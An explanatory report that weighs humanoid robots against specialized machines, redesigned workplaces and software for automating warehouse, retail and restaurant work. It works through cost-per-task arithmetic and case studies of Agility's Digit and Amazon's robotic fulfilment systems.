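# Is a human-like body necessary to automate restaurant, retail and warehouse work?

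## The four ways to automate physical service work

Physical service work is moving, picking, packing, shelving, cooking, serving and selling goods in warehouses, shops and restaurants. Automating it means giving some of that work to machines or software. Companies have done this for decades, mostly with equipment that looks nothing like a person, such as conveyor belts, sorting machines and self-steering carts. Barfield (2025) reported in *Amazon robotics lead casts doubt on eye-catching humanoids* that Amazon alone has deployed more than one million robots. For comparison, the International Federation of Robotics counts a little over 4.5 million industrial robots worldwide.

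Humanoid robots now draw much of the attention and a good deal of the money. They have roughly human size and reach, two arms and usually two legs, and their makers intend them for places built for people. Mason (2026), in *Should robots be generalists or specialists?*, points out that the first robots existed only in science fiction and were all humanoids, and that engineers worked out from the 1960s onward that useful robots could take other shapes. Whether warehouses, shops and restaurants need the human shape depends first on what the work consists of.

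### The tasks inside a job

Suppose a customer orders and pays for a mug, a toothbrush and a phone charger online. Software then sends a list to a picker, the worker who collects the goods. The picker walks to the right aisle (travel), looks for the right slot on the shelf (finding), takes hold of the mug (grasping) and sets it in a tote, a standard plastic bin (placing). The picker repeats these steps for the toothbrush and the charger. Sometimes there are exceptions, such as an empty slot, a barcode that does not scan or a cracked mug. A person usually handles these without thinking of them as a separate task.

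A restaurant order has the same parts in different proportions. A customer at a counter asks for a burger and fries and pays. A cook puts the patty on the grill and lowers a basket into the fryer. Cooking is mostly heat and timing, with grasping and placing before and after. Someone assembles the burger, finds the right bag, carries it a few steps, and later washes the dishes. Exceptions are common, such as an allergy, a dropped basket, or a customer holding somebody else's drink.

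In warehouses, at least, very little of this work is done by hand. *Order Picking Systems*, a chapter of *Logistics Systems Design*, divides the cost of manual picking in an aisle into travel (50 percent), search (20), extracting the item (15), setup (10) and miscellaneous (5). *Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Batt and Gallino, 2018) cites estimates that picking accounts for 55 to 65 percent of a warehouse's total operating cost. If both sets of figures held for the same warehouse, walking would account for 28 to 33 percent of its operating cost, and taking items off the shelf for only 8 to 10 percent. This is a rough calculation from textbook-style averages for warehouses where people walk to the goods, and a real site could differ a lot. Still, the large share spent on walking explains why the first big savings came from machines that had no fingers.

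Grasping accounts for a large share of the difficulty, though only a small share of the cost. A machine that only travels needs a flat floor and a map, but one that grasps must handle objects as different as a mug, a toothbrush and a plastic bag, in any position, without breaking them.

### Four paths and one pile of dishes

There are four ways to take such work off people, and a pile of dirty plates will do to tell them apart.

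A humanoid robot would wash dishes the way a person does. It would stand at the sink, pick up each plate, scrub it, check it, rinse it and put it in the rack. It would need arms, a grip that can hold wet china, and cameras and software good enough to spot dried egg.

A specialized machine has a body designed for one task or a narrow family of tasks. A dishwasher, for example, is a closed box that sprays hot water and detergent over everything at once. It has no arms or camera, and it washes every plate, clean or dirty, because washing the clean ones adds almost nothing to the cost.

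Environment redesign means changing the building, the containers or the process so that simple machines can do the work. A canteen, for example, could buy plates of a single size, clear tables straight into standard racks, and set the counter at the height of a conveyor that pushes the racks through the wash. Simple machines would be enough because the plates would arrive in the same position every time.

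Software-only automation removes, shifts or directs physical work without a robot that handles goods. An ordering app that asks takeaway customers whether they want cutlery can leave less cutlery for staff to handle. Scheduling software can have one worker run full dishwasher loads between rushes instead of half-loads all evening. A person or a machine still has to wash the dishes.

The paths mix in practice. A dishwasher, for example, does the scrubbing, but a person still has to grasp and place the dishes to load and unload it. Humanoid makers see both an opportunity and a problem in that remaining work. In Figure's *Roadmap to a positive future powered by AI*, written when building a complete robot was still the first step in the company's plan, the founder named unloading the dishwasher as an everyday task that was extremely hard for robots.

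In 2014 the economist David Autor called the redesign path "environmental control". He argued that most automated systems are brittle, so engineers simplify the surroundings until the systems can work. Robots install windshields on new cars moving down an assembly line, yet a repair company sends a technician to replace a broken one, because removing the damaged glass, preparing the frame and fitting a new pane required more adaptation on the spot than any robot of the time could manage. Autor's broader example is the car, which works poorly away from smooth pavement, so people paved a good part of the land.

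Autor contrasted environmental control with a second approach, machine learning, in which a program infers how to do a task from many examples because nobody can write down the rules. People know how to pick up an egg, for example, but can't say exactly how they do it. Environmental control changes the workplace so that the machine never has to pick up an egg, or always picks it up from the same cup, whereas machine learning is an attempt to train the machine to handle eggs. Much of the current debate about robots is about which approach is cheaper, a question already present in Autor's account.

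The philosopher Luciano Floridi drew a similar idea from robotics, where a robot's envelope is the three-dimensional space that bounds its reach. In *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, Floridi (2011) used "enveloping" to mean fitting the world to what machines can do. On this account, a dishwasher is a robot sold with its envelope, and a factory is an envelope that its owners fitted around the machines inside. Specialized machines and redesigned buildings therefore both automate work by controlling the machine's surroundings, at different scales.

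Floridi also warned that once the surroundings suit the technology, people may have to adjust to it too, because that is the best or only way to make things work. This applies to any worker who stays on in a building laid out for machines.

A more capable machine needs less enveloping because it can work in a messier place. The appeal of a humanoid robot is that if it really did match a person, the workplace would need no redesign.

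### What "human-like" means

"Human-like" bundles together at least four properties, and a buyer can have any of them without the others.

Legs help a robot reach its work over stairs and broken ground, but they are a disadvantage on a flat floor. Joydeep Biswas, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, explained why in a discussion that AIhub (2026) published. If the job is to pick up a block and put it somewhere else, a robot on wheels has a stable base, and its software mostly has to plan positions. A humanoid's software also has to plan forces, velocities and accelerations, so the planning problem has far more dimensions.

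Two arms with human reach let a robot lift boxes and access shelves set at heights that suit people. The arms work just as well on a wheeled base or a fixed post. Five-fingered hands matter when the job involves tools made for hands, such as a knife or ladle. A clamp or suction cup may be enough for a carton or tote.

The last property is software that can learn many tasks. It is currently usually a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers train these models on recorded robot motion and, increasingly, on video of people at work. The models can control machines of almost any shape. *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids* (Popa, 2026) describes R-noid, a robot that packs orders and loads boxes in kitchens and warehouses. Robot.com supplies its partly human-shaped body,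 which has wheels instead of legs, and another company, Physical Intelligence, supplies the general AI software that runs it.

There are also robots with fully human-shaped bodies whose software does only one narrow job, which makes them expensive specialized machines.

Even companies that make humanoids drop human features when another design suits the task better. Digit, a humanoid that Agility Robotics built to lift things in warehouses, has knees that bend backward like a bird's legs. Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, said on stage that "knees get in the way of picking things up" (Goldman, 2024).

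### Built for people, or built for the job

The main argument for a human shape is that workplaces already suit human bodies and that one body could do many jobs. A humanoid robot could therefore start work without changes to the layout, and a manufacturer could mass-produce a single product instead of building a new machine for every task. Figure, a humanoid robot company, makes both points. Its founder contrasts building environments for robots with building robots for the human environment. He also contrasts making millions of kinds of robot for separate tasks with making one humanoid that does millions of tasks. Figure chose to build a humanoid, with two legs, two arms, hands and a screen for a face.

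Agility's founders started from the same idea. *Humanoid maker Agility Robotics to go public through SPAC merger* (Demaitre, 2026) reports that co-founder Jonathan Hurst described the aim as useful physical work "in environments designed for people". Both companies sell humanoids, and Agility made its case while announcing a stock-market listing that it expects to raise more than $620 million, so the optimism is also a pitch to investors. Hurst said the company looked at hundreds of applications for its general-purpose body and picked one to begin with, moving bins and totes.

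The opposing view is that a robot's design should start from its function. "From function, we derive form," Tye Brady, Amazon's chief roboticist, told the news agency AFP in November 2025. He called the flashy humanoids of the time technology for its own sake. Brady accepted that legs help on stairs and uneven ground, but he saw the value in the hands and what controls them, because the robot's task after walking somewhere will probably require touch and manipulation. Barfield noted that Amazon's touch-sensing robot at the time was a large assembly fixed to the floor.

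Romain Moulin, who runs Exotec, a company that sells specialized warehouse robots, once compared humanoids for warehouses to "designing planes to flap their wings", according to Robotics and Automation News. In *Beyond the humanoid hype*, Moulin (2025) asks whether anyone would rather have a humanoid or a dishwasher do the dishes. Every extra joint, sensor and motor adds to the price, and the dishwasher does without nearly all of them. Moulin also considers a humanoid that is as fast and agile as a human picker, and cheaper. The warehouse would still be laid out for people who walk around fetching things, and any further gain in speed would have to come from changing that layout.

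This argument works well for a company that builds new warehouses. It is weaker for a shop owner with a lease, a narrow stockroom and twenty small chores a day, who can't redesign much and would gladly take the cheap humanoid in Moulin's example. Moulin more or less concedes this, saying that humanoids make sense where tasks vary widely and the space was designed for human bodies, if costs fall far enough. Amazon, where Brady works, has a financial interest in both approaches. It owns an enormous fleet of non-humanoid robots and designs its buildings around them, so it knows in advance what the robots need to do. It has also invested in Agility, which makes humanoids.

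People with less to sell tend to be closer to the function-first view. Biswas described the built-for-people argument, in which a humanoid is a drop-in replacement for a person, but said it assumes that the humanoid works. As of November 2026, Biswas said, that was "absolutely not the case", and humanoids were rarely the right solution for an application. Biswas, a researcher, is nonetheless enthusiastic about humanoids and involved in RoboCup, the robot soccer tournament that will have only humanoid soccer in 2028. In the same discussion, Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol suggested that several robots of different shapes could provide generality by working together.

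Mason, who argued the specialist side in a debate at the robotics conference IROS in 2026, pictures all possible tasks as a map on which a specialist robot covers a small area and a generalist covers a large one. Few people would want to rely on a generalist alone. In a home kitchen, the person is the generalist, and the dishwasher, rice cooker and blender are the specialists. Mason thinks the right mix depends on the application.

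Akash Gupta proposes one such mix for large warehouses. Gupta heads GreyOrange, whose software coordinates fleets of different machines, so the company benefits when warehouses use mixed fleets. In Automated Warehouse's *Humanoids in warehouses*, Gupta has specialized systems do the high-volume work and humanoids handle exceptions, such as a tipped tote, a jam or a strap dangling in a sorter. An automated storage system that delivers 400 units an hour loses 100 of them in a fifteen-minute stoppage. A humanoid that cleared the jam in five minutes would save most of those units, no matter how slowly it picks. Gupta presents this as a forecast, and most humanoid deployments are still pilots.

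Half of the argument for humanoids is that they can do many jobs, which is really a claim about software. A wheeled robot with two arms can do many jobs if it has a good general model, and a humanoid that runs one program does only one. A human-like body also lets a robot use stairs, high shelves, door handles and knives. Most warehouse floors are already flat, because people have always pushed carts across them.

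### Cost per hour and cost per task

To compare a humanoid with a dishwasher, or with a person, takes two formulas. The first spreads everything the owner pays over the hours in which the machine does useful work:

cost per productive hour = (purchase and setup + service over the machine's life) / productive hours

The second divides by throughput, the units of work finished per hour:

cost per task = cost per productive hour / tasks per hour

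With invented round numbers, for a machine that costs $90,000 to buy and install and $60,000 to service, and that works 15,000 useful hours in its life at 50 tasks an hour:

($90,000 + $60,000) / 15,000 hours = $10 per productive hour

$10 / 50 tasks per hour = $0.20 per task

A person who does 100 tasks an hour at a fully loaded labor cost (wage plus taxes, benefits and other employment costs) of $25 an hour costs $0.25 per task. The machine is therefore cheaper per task, even though it works at half the speed. If the site has only 5,000 hours of work for the machine, each task costs $0.60, assuming the service bill stays the same, and the person is cheaper. A machine's utilization, the share of its available hours spent on useful work, can matter more than its purchase price.

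The arguments about body shape concern different terms in these two formulas. Moulin's point about joints and sensors concerns the purchase price, while the speed of specialized machines affects tasks per hour. The best argument for a general-purpose robot is that it may work more productive hours, since it could unload boxes in the morning and wash dishes at night, when a specialized machine would stand idle. Figure measures its costs by the hour in much this way. But hourly cost alone makes a slow robot look better than it is, so a buyer needs the second formula too.

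Neither formula has a line for the intervention rate, or how often a person must step in to help. It belongs under service but is easy to leave out. In the example above, one minute of a worker's time costs about $0.42. If the machine needs that minute once every ten tasks, its cost per task rises from $0.20 to about $0.24, which removes nearly all of its cost advantage over the person.

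## Humanoids in warehouses: Agility's Digit

Digit is the easiest humanoid to apply these formulas to, because its maker, Agility, had to disclose its prices, costs and sales in merger filings. Agility listed on Nasdaq on November 5, 2026 by merging with Churchill Capital Corp XI, a special purpose acquisition company, or SPAC (a listed shell that raises money first and finds a business to merge with later). Crowe (2026) points out in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* that Figure, Apptronik and the other private American humanoid makers have published nothing comparable.

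### What Digit does on a shift

GXO Logistics, which runs warehouses for other companies, tried Digit in late 2023 and signed a multi-year rental contract in June 2024. At GXO's site in Flowery Branch, Georgia, wheeled mobile robots bring plastic totes to Digit, which lifts them off and sets them on a conveyor, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). Agility's fleet software, called Arc, coordinates the handoffs. The investment research firm Sacra describes a routine in which Digit takes totes from shelves, gripping each one with a pair of mitts, walking it to the conveyor and going back for another.

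Digit's task is a small part of warehouse work. The wheeled robots have already done most of the travel, and Digit never touches the goods inside the tote. Its grasping and placing are about the easiest kind, since the totes are much alike.

The other jobs Agility suggests for Digit are similar. Agility Robotics' *FAQs* mention unloading carts and conveyors, stacking empty totes and, in factories, carrying parts to the assembly line. The company describes these as "high volume and low variability jobs", but elsewhere on the same page it recommends fixed machinery for "high volume, low variety work". The two statements are consistent only if Digit's niche is moving goods between machines in existing buildings, where a cart and a conveyor are a few yards apart and nobody wants to pay for a custom link. Agility makes roughly that argument when it writes of bridging "islands of automation".

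The current, fourth version of Digit is 5 feet 9 inches tall, weighs 140 pounds and lifts up to 35 pounds, according to Contrary Research. Sacra puts its battery life at two to three hours of heavy use or up to eight hours of lighter work. It then walks to a charging dock. Agility says it can work up to 20 hours a day. The site needs dry indoor floors, temperatures between freezing and 35°C, a robust Wi-Fi network and a 208–240 volt supply for the dock.

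For each new customer, Agility first tries the task at its own facility, then in an unused part of the customer's building, and then for 90 days in live operations. The company says Digit works on its own in production, and that a person drives it remotely (teleoperation) only to map a new site or to teach new skills off-site.

### Totes, hours and sites

GXO says Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes at Flowery Branch. This is the best evidence any humanoid maker has from a named warehouse customer, but it is hard to interpret. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) notes that neither GXO nor Agility has disclosed how many robots moved the totes, over how many hours or at what rate. Agility's investor slides from October 2026 list three robots at GXO.

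About 28 months, or some 600 weekdays, passed between the June 2024 contract and GXO's October 2026 announcement. If the true total is close to 100,000 totes, Digit moved about 165 per weekday across the whole site. A person moving one tote every 20 seconds would finish that many in under an hour. The total could be well above 100,000, since GXO gives only a minimum, and Digit may have stood idle because few totes came its way. But the figure is not evidence that a robot did a full shift of human work.

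Agility also reports that Digit is about 98 percent accurate at GXO "while on-task". That could mean a person has to step in for one tote in fifty. The figure also excludes time when the robot is charging, waiting or stopped by a fault. Nobody has published Digit's uptime, its intervention rate or its speed compared with a person's, so its cost per task is unknown.

Agility reports more than 65,000 operating hours across all its customers over nearly three years. Ten robots running two 10-hour shifts, six days a week, would log about that much in one year. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* estimates that roughly 75 Digits were in place by mid-2026, with a plausible range of 40 to 150. If there were 75, each has averaged fewer than 900 hours, or about five months of a single shift, though many may have arrived recently.

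Agility reported nine customer facilities in its filing and aims for up to 25 by the end of 2027, but New Market Pitch found public evidence of steady daily work at only two, GXO's warehouse and auto-parts maker Schaeffler's plant in Cheraw, South Carolina. Schaeffler has said that three Digits work in its American plants, while Agility's slides show eight, according to Nexithon Technologies. Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm contracted for seven after a pilot and was deploying three of them in the spring of 2026.

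*Agility上市，人形机器人开始计算“转化率”*, an article on the Chinese business site TMTPost, reports that GXO said in August 2026 that it had run 45 humanoid pilots with several suppliers, had no humanoids in full production and had earned no return on them. GXO apparently doesn't count even Flowery Branch as full production. In October it nevertheless extended Digit to two more warehouses, in Statesville, North Carolina, and Lebanon, Tennessee, starting in early 2027. TMTPost's explanation is that GXO is paying to learn, particularly whether a second and third site take less time and engineering than the first. Because GXO has already seen the robot up close, its repeat order is good evidence that Digit works, but it is weaker evidence that Digit earns a return, which GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, still puts a couple of years away.

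### The accounts and the 1,000-robot order

In 2025 Agility had net sales of $1.8 million and an operating loss of $140 million. In *Agility Robotics*, an analysis of the September filing for the venture capital firm Dynamo, Sankar (2026) found that 87 percent of those sales came from robots sold outright. Nearly two thirds of sales came from companies that also own shares in Agility. In the first half of 2026 revenue fell to $174,362, with no robot sales. At the rental price Agility now quotes, that would cover the rent on three or four robots for the six months.

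The listing raised less than the $620 million Agility had expected because many Churchill shareholders took their money back. The final sum was about $465 million before expenses, according to Rojas (2026) in *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker*. The shares closed at $11.51 on the first day, above the $10 merger price, but had dropped to $8.75 by November 9.

Nearly all of Agility's expected growth depends on Digit 5, the next version of the robot, which customers can rent or buy. Renting, known as robots-as-a-service, costs about $8,500 a month, including software and maintenance, plus $25,000 for setup, and Agility keeps the robot. Buying costs about $200,000 plus $20,000 for setup, then about $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Over the five-year life that Agility assumes, renting costs $535,000 and buying costs $400,000. These prices are illustrative,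 but Sankar found one real order close to them, in which an investor in Agility agreed to pay $210,000 each for five robots.

Agility estimates that the materials for one Digit 5 cost about $150,000 at launch. Its targets are $75,000 when it builds 1,000 robots a year and $30,000 at 10,000 a year, but it has built only about ten of the new robots so far.

The headline order, worth more than $300 million, is a single three-year rental contract for 1,000 Digit 5 robots. The customer, which Agility has not named, is a related party. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, noted in June that the order depends on Agility reaching certain milestones, and Sankar adds that these can include product features and specifications that Digit 5 must meet. The customer also receives warrants (rights to buy Agility shares) as the robots go into service. Agility will subtract the value of those warrants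 from its sales, so it will report less than $300 million even if all 1,000 robots go into service.

The filing also contains an illustrative schedule of about 800 Digit 5 robots at work in 2027, 7,000 in 2030 and up to 25,000 in 2035. The 2027 figure looks especially hard to reach because Agility plans to supply a few early customers in the first half of that year and open general sales only near the end. Its factory in Salem, Oregon, could in principle build 10,000 robots a year. Black (2026), in *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype*, calls that a stretch goal, given that the United States installs about 37,000 industrial robots a year.

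### What an hour of Digit costs

The first formula needs only the five-year payments and the hours. Agility's cost model has the robot working two 10-hour shifts, six days a week:

20 hours × 6 days × 52 weeks × 5 years = 31,200 hours

$400,000 / 31,200 hours = about $13 per hour, if bought

$535,000 / 31,200 hours = about $17 per hour, if rented

Agility compares this with a worker who costs $30.50 an hour including benefits. Digit is much cheaper on these terms, but many buildings run only one shift. At 40 hours a week, the five-year total falls to 10,400 hours, and the same payments come to about $38 an hour for a bought robot and $51 for a rented one. *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor* (Rojas, 2026) puts the break-even for a rented Digit at about 68 hours a week. Sankar assumes cheaper labor, at $24 to $28 an hour, and puts the break-even at 300 to 350 hours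 a month, which is also about two shifts. Schaeffler's Cheraw plant runs its robots for eight hours a day.

All of this assumes that Digit gets as much done in an hour as a person. Agility has not published Digit's speed and sets targets separately with each customer. Rojas's rule of thumb for humanoids in general is that it takes two robots to match one worker. At half human speed, Digit's cost for the same amount of work would double.

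| Cost of one human hour's worth of work | Bought | Rented |
|---|---|---|
| Two 10-hour shifts, six days a week, human speed | $13 | $17 |
| Two 10-hour shifts, six days a week, half speed | $26 | $34 |
| One 40-hour week, human speed | $38 | $51 |
| One 40-hour week, half speed | $77 | $103 |

At half speed, even the busy rented robot costs more than the $30.50 worker. It would need to work about 135 hours a week to break even, or more than 19 hours a day with no days off. A bought robot is slightly cheaper than the worker on two shifts but much more expensive on one. The costs in this table range from $13 to $103 for a single robot at a single set of prices. General forecasts for humanoids also vary widely, and include the $2 and $35 an hour in the title of Minevich (2026), *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*

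Payback, the time a machine takes to earn back its price, gives the same picture from the buyer's side. A bought Digit costs $220,000 up front and $36,000 a year after that. At human speed on two 10-hour shifts it would replace $190,320 of labor a year:

$220,000 / ($190,320 − $36,000) = about 1.4 years

Running the robot 20 hours a day, seven days a week, would shorten the payback period only to about 1.2 years, so any promise of a much faster payback at these prices must leave something out. At half speed on the two-shift schedule, payback takes 3.7 years. With one shift of 40 hours a week at full human speed, it takes eight years, three more than the robot's expected life. At half speed on one shift, the labor saved doesn't cover the maintenance fee, so the robot never pays for itself.

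Even the good cases leave out several costs. The customer gives up floor space for Digit's fenced area, and someone has to deal with the totes it drops or can't lift. A person who moves totes for part of the day usually does other work too, so the warehouse may not save a whole wage. The five-year life is also an assumption. In 2025, Agility wrote down the value of its equipment, which is mostly deployed robots, by $2.8 million. The filing does not identify which equipment lost value, but Sankar interprets the write-down as Agility writing off older robots early.

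Agility also has to recover its own costs, because under the rental plan it pays for each robot before collecting rent. It told investors that a rented Digit would earn back its hardware cost in about a year and a half, according to TMTPost. Sankar's estimate, which subtracts the cost of servicing the robot, is 21 months at launch. Neither figure includes research or administration, which account for much of the company's losses. Black sees a mismatch because a year's rent is about $100,000, less than the $125,000 of materials in a fourth-generation Digit. That seems too harsh, because the big contract runs for three years. The harder problem is that Agility has to build those 1,000 robots, with about $150 million in materials at launch cost, before it receives the rent on them.

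### Fences now, and perhaps no fences later

Digit currently works inside what Agility calls a workcell. Physical barriers separate the robot from passing workers, and the entrance has safety interlocks, which typically stop a machine when somebody opens the gate. Digit uses cameras, lidar and depth sensors to pause or steer around obstacles, but it is the barriers that protect people. Agility says that a fall would endanger nobody because nobody is in the workcell with the robot.

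The workcell also weakens the argument that a humanoid can work in a building designed for people without changes to the building. Digit doesn't need new shelves or conveyors, which saves money compared with most warehouse machinery, but it does need a fenced area that people stay out of. The fence is what Floridi calls an envelope, though a cheap one. It also makes each intervention slower, because a worker who goes in to pick up a fallen tote normally has to stop the robot first.

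In 2023, Amazon tested two Digits in a warehouse south of Seattle, where they moved empty totes. The robots could do the task, but only in an area closed to employees. According to TMTPost, Agility's Jonathan Hurst recalled that when the two companies discussed a larger rollout, Amazon said it had spent three or four years certifying its own wheeled robot and asked how a robot that has to balance to stand could ever be certified. An Agility spokesperson told GeekWire in June 2026 that the company had completed several pilots with Amazon and looked forward to working with it again once the next version arrived.

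Agility designed Digit 5 to work near people without a fence. *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026) describes three layers of protection: sensors and AI software that detect people, lights and sounds that signal what the robot is about to do, and an independent safety controller. If Digit 5 meets a safety situation it can't interpret, it is meant to put down its load and squat into a seated position, according to Black. Squatting matters because cutting the power, the usual way to make a machine safe, can topple a robot that balances to stay upright. The robot will also carry a tablet with an emergency-stop button and manual controls.

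The new robot is also much bigger, weighing 284 pounds, twice as much as the current one. It can lift 50 pounds and reach shelves more than seven feet up. Agility says it works for 90 minutes on a nine-minute charge, which would let it fill a 20-hour day. The company is therefore proposing to remove the fence while doubling the robot's weight. That may turn out fine, but nobody can judge from experience yet because customers will not have Digit 5 before 2027. GXO's two new warehouses will start with the fourth version and switch later, so they will probably open with fences.

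Without the fence, Digit could also move between jobs and so fill more hours. Agility's cost case therefore depends on its safety case.

### Other humanoids in logistics

GXO has not committed itself to Agility alone. It also rents robots from Reflex Robotics, which have two arms on a wheeled base, and on November 12, 2026 it signed a letter of intent with Apptronik for up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids over four years. The letter does not oblige GXO to take any robots. Nexithon Technologies reports that GXO and Apptronik have already tried more than 50 logistics tasks at Apptronik's test site and that the first deployments should come in North America in late 2027. Apptronik introduced Apollo in 2023 as a walking robot whose upper body can also ride on wheels or sit on a fixed mount, so GXO could end up with Apollos that don't walk.

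Reported speeds are higher in parcel sorting, where the robot can stay in one place. Robotera, a Chinese maker, reportedly raised its rate from 100 to 1,200 parcels an hour. If that is the rate of one robot, it handles a parcel every three seconds, which leaves no time to walk. Figure's walking humanoid has done similar work, turning packages on a conveyor so that a scanner can read the labels. In June 2025 the company reported an average of about four seconds per package, with the robot standing at the belt throughout. Both rates are faster than any published for Digit, but they are for a different task, and neither comes with a price.

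Large shipment figures for humanoids are also weak evidence that the robots are doing useful work. Alex Zhou, who founded the robotic-hand company LinkerBot, estimated that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025 and that only a few thousand were working. Zhou told Bloomberg that most of the others went to entertainment.

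## Rebuilding the warehouse: Amazon

Digit carries totes a few yards within an existing building. Amazon instead rebuilt its warehouses so that machines bring the stock to the worker. Following one toothbrush through an Amazon warehouse shows which tasks the redesign removed and which remain.

### Shelves that come to the picker

In a conventional warehouse, products sit in fixed slots and pickers walk to them. In March 2012, Amazon agreed to buy Kiva Systems, a Massachusetts company, for about $775 million in cash, according to BTW Media. Kiva made drive units, low wheeled robots that slide under a set of shelves, lift it and carry it to a worker who stays in one place. Engineers call this layout goods-to-person.

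Amazon's movable shelves, or pods, are fabric bookcases about a meter wide and up to 2.5 meters tall. Elastic bands across the front keep items from falling out on the way, according to *Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues at Amazon Robotics. A worker called a stower puts the toothbrush into any bin with room for it, perhaps between a novel and a bottle of shampoo, and software records which bin. Amazon mixes products deliberately. If copies of a product sit in many pods, two stations rarely need the same pod at once, according to *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), an article from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). When an order comes in, a drive unit brings a pod containing the toothbrush to a picker, who finds the toothbrush, pulls it out and puts it in a tote.

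Amazon's pickers no longer have to walk to the shelves or search for the right one. Walking and searching make up most of the cost of picking by hand, and Amazon removed both without having robots handle individual items. Pickers still have to look through a crowded bin, grasp the right item and deal with anything that is wrong. They use a step ladder to reach the top bins, which are about eight feet up.

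The drive units can be simple because Amazon controls the floor they run on. Hercules, which replaced Kiva's original machine, carries about 567 kilograms and is about 20 centimeters high. It reads its position from coded markers on the floor and follows directions from central software, in an area that people mostly stay out of. When a unit breaks down or runs over a fallen bottle, workers may have to close off a much larger area to enter safely. BTW Media cites a 2019 MIT project with Amazon which found that such closures can block travel lanes and leave pickers waiting. Amazon also says that DeepFleet, its AI system for routing the robots, makes their travel 10 percent more efficient. The technical paper on DeepFleet tests how well it predicts robot movements, not how much it improves travel efficiency.

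### Totes instead of shelves

Sequoia, which Amazon first installed in Houston in 2023, stores products in totes instead of tall pods. Mobile robots carry the tote holding the toothbrush to a gantry, a frame with moving lifts, which presents it to a worker at a height between mid-thigh and mid-chest. After the worker takes out the toothbrush, an arm called Sparrow, which handles single products with suction cups, gathers the leftover stock from partly empty totes so that only full ones go back into storage. Amazon says Sequoia can identify and store incoming goods up to 75 percent faster and move an order through the building up to 25 percent faster.

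The site in Shreveport, Louisiana, is the largest version so far. Its Sequoia system can hold more than 30 million items, five times as many as the one in Houston, according to Amazon. Once the toothbrush is in a package, other machines can take over. Robin, an arm with suction cups, lifts packages off a conveyor and sets them on small mobile robots for sorting. Cardinal, another arm, reads the label and loads the package into a cart, and a wheeled robot called Proteus drives the cart to the loading dock. Packages are far easier for an arm to handle than toothbrushes because Amazon labels them and chooses their shape.

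| Task | Fixed shelves | Movable shelves | Sequoia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting to the item | Picker | Drive unit | Mobile robots and gantry |
| Finding the right shelf or tote | Picker | Software | Software |
| Finding and grasping the item | Picker | Picker, or a robot arm on some high and low rows | Picker |
| Missing, damaged or stuck goods | Workers | Workers | Workers |

### A million robots, a few thousand arms

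In October 2026 Scott Dresser, who runs Amazon's robotics business, told the technology site Ars Technica that Amazon had more than a million robots, most of which move things. According to Huxiu's report on the same interview, only thousands are arms that can grasp a product or package. If "thousands" means fewer than ten thousand, the arms are under 1 percent of the fleet. Amazon expects to more than double the number of arms during 2026.

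Amazon also says that robots play a role in 75 percent of customer orders. That figure includes orders for which a drive unit brought the shelf and a person did everything else.

Robin has the longest public record of any of the arms. It has to choose which parcel to lift from a heap on a conveyor. Engineers first wrote rules, such as taking the largest or the highest parcel. But the largest may have a small one lying on it, and the highest may be a mostly buried box with one corner sticking up. They then trained a model on records of past picks to predict which attempt would succeed. In a production test with about 1.16 million picks for each method, the model succeeded 93.73 percent of the time and the best rule 92.28 percent. Robin was by then handling up to 6 million packages a day, according to *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (2023). At that volume, the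 model would have about 87,000 fewer failed picks a day.

Amazon has kept working on the small share of picks that still fail. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that adjusts the position and angle of the suction cups before each pick. Over two million picks in test cells, missed picks fell from 2.23 to 1.80 percent. The arm picked up two packages at once slightly more often, perhaps because its lifting had improved.

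### Putting items on the shelf

Grasping loose products took longer to automate. Amazon ran public contests from 2015 to 2017 in which university and company teams built robots to pick and stow goods. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris, Berenson and colleagues, 2016) reports that fifteen teams used robots with more than one arm and nine used a single arm. The 2017 winner succeeded in 72 percent of its grasps and took 30 seconds per attempt.

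Amazon introduced Vulcan, its first robot with a sense of touch, in May 2025. One version stows items and the other picks them. Both work on the fabric pods and are meant for the highest and lowest rows, so that people can work on the middle ones. Amazon says Vulcan can handle about 75 percent of the types of items the company stores.

*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes the stowing version. A person takes items out of incoming totes, sets aside damaged items and kinds the robot can't handle, such as liquids, and puts the rest on a conveyor. That person feeds three robot stations, each of which keeps up to 32 items in a wall of slots. When a pod arrives, cameras photograph it, and vision models trained to see past the elastic bands estimate how much room each bin has, or would have if its contents were pushed together. Software then picks the best pairing of item and bin.

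A hook on a separate frame pulls the bands aside. The main arm grips the item between two paddles with small built-in conveyor belts. It slides a thin aluminum plank into the bin, pushes the contents to one side and runs the belts to feed the item into the gap. Force sensors measure how hard the plank is pushing and how wide the gap is. If the gap is too narrow, the arm keeps the item and returns it to the wall for another try.

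The system made more than 500,000 stows in a working warehouse, and human observers labeled the outcomes of the most recent 100,000 attempts. The robot succeeded in 85.86 percent of them. In another 9.31 percent, the item stayed safely in the gripper, so the failure only wasted time. The remaining 4.83 percent created extra work for people. Something fell to the floor in 3.77 percent of attempts, the robot damaged something in 0.24 percent, and the rest were faults such as an item left sticking out. The robot succeeded 91 percent of the time when the bin already had a gap, and 67 percent when the plank had to make one.

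In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 units an hour, while people on the same floor averaged 243. Stowing speed depends on which goods arrive and how full the pods are, and using the same floor holds much of that constant. The comparison still favors the robots somewhat, because a person has already removed the items they can't handle. Amazon's design target is 300 units an hour, for more than 20 hours a day. In a separate test, a model that learned which attempts were likely to fail raised the stowing rate by about 7 percent.

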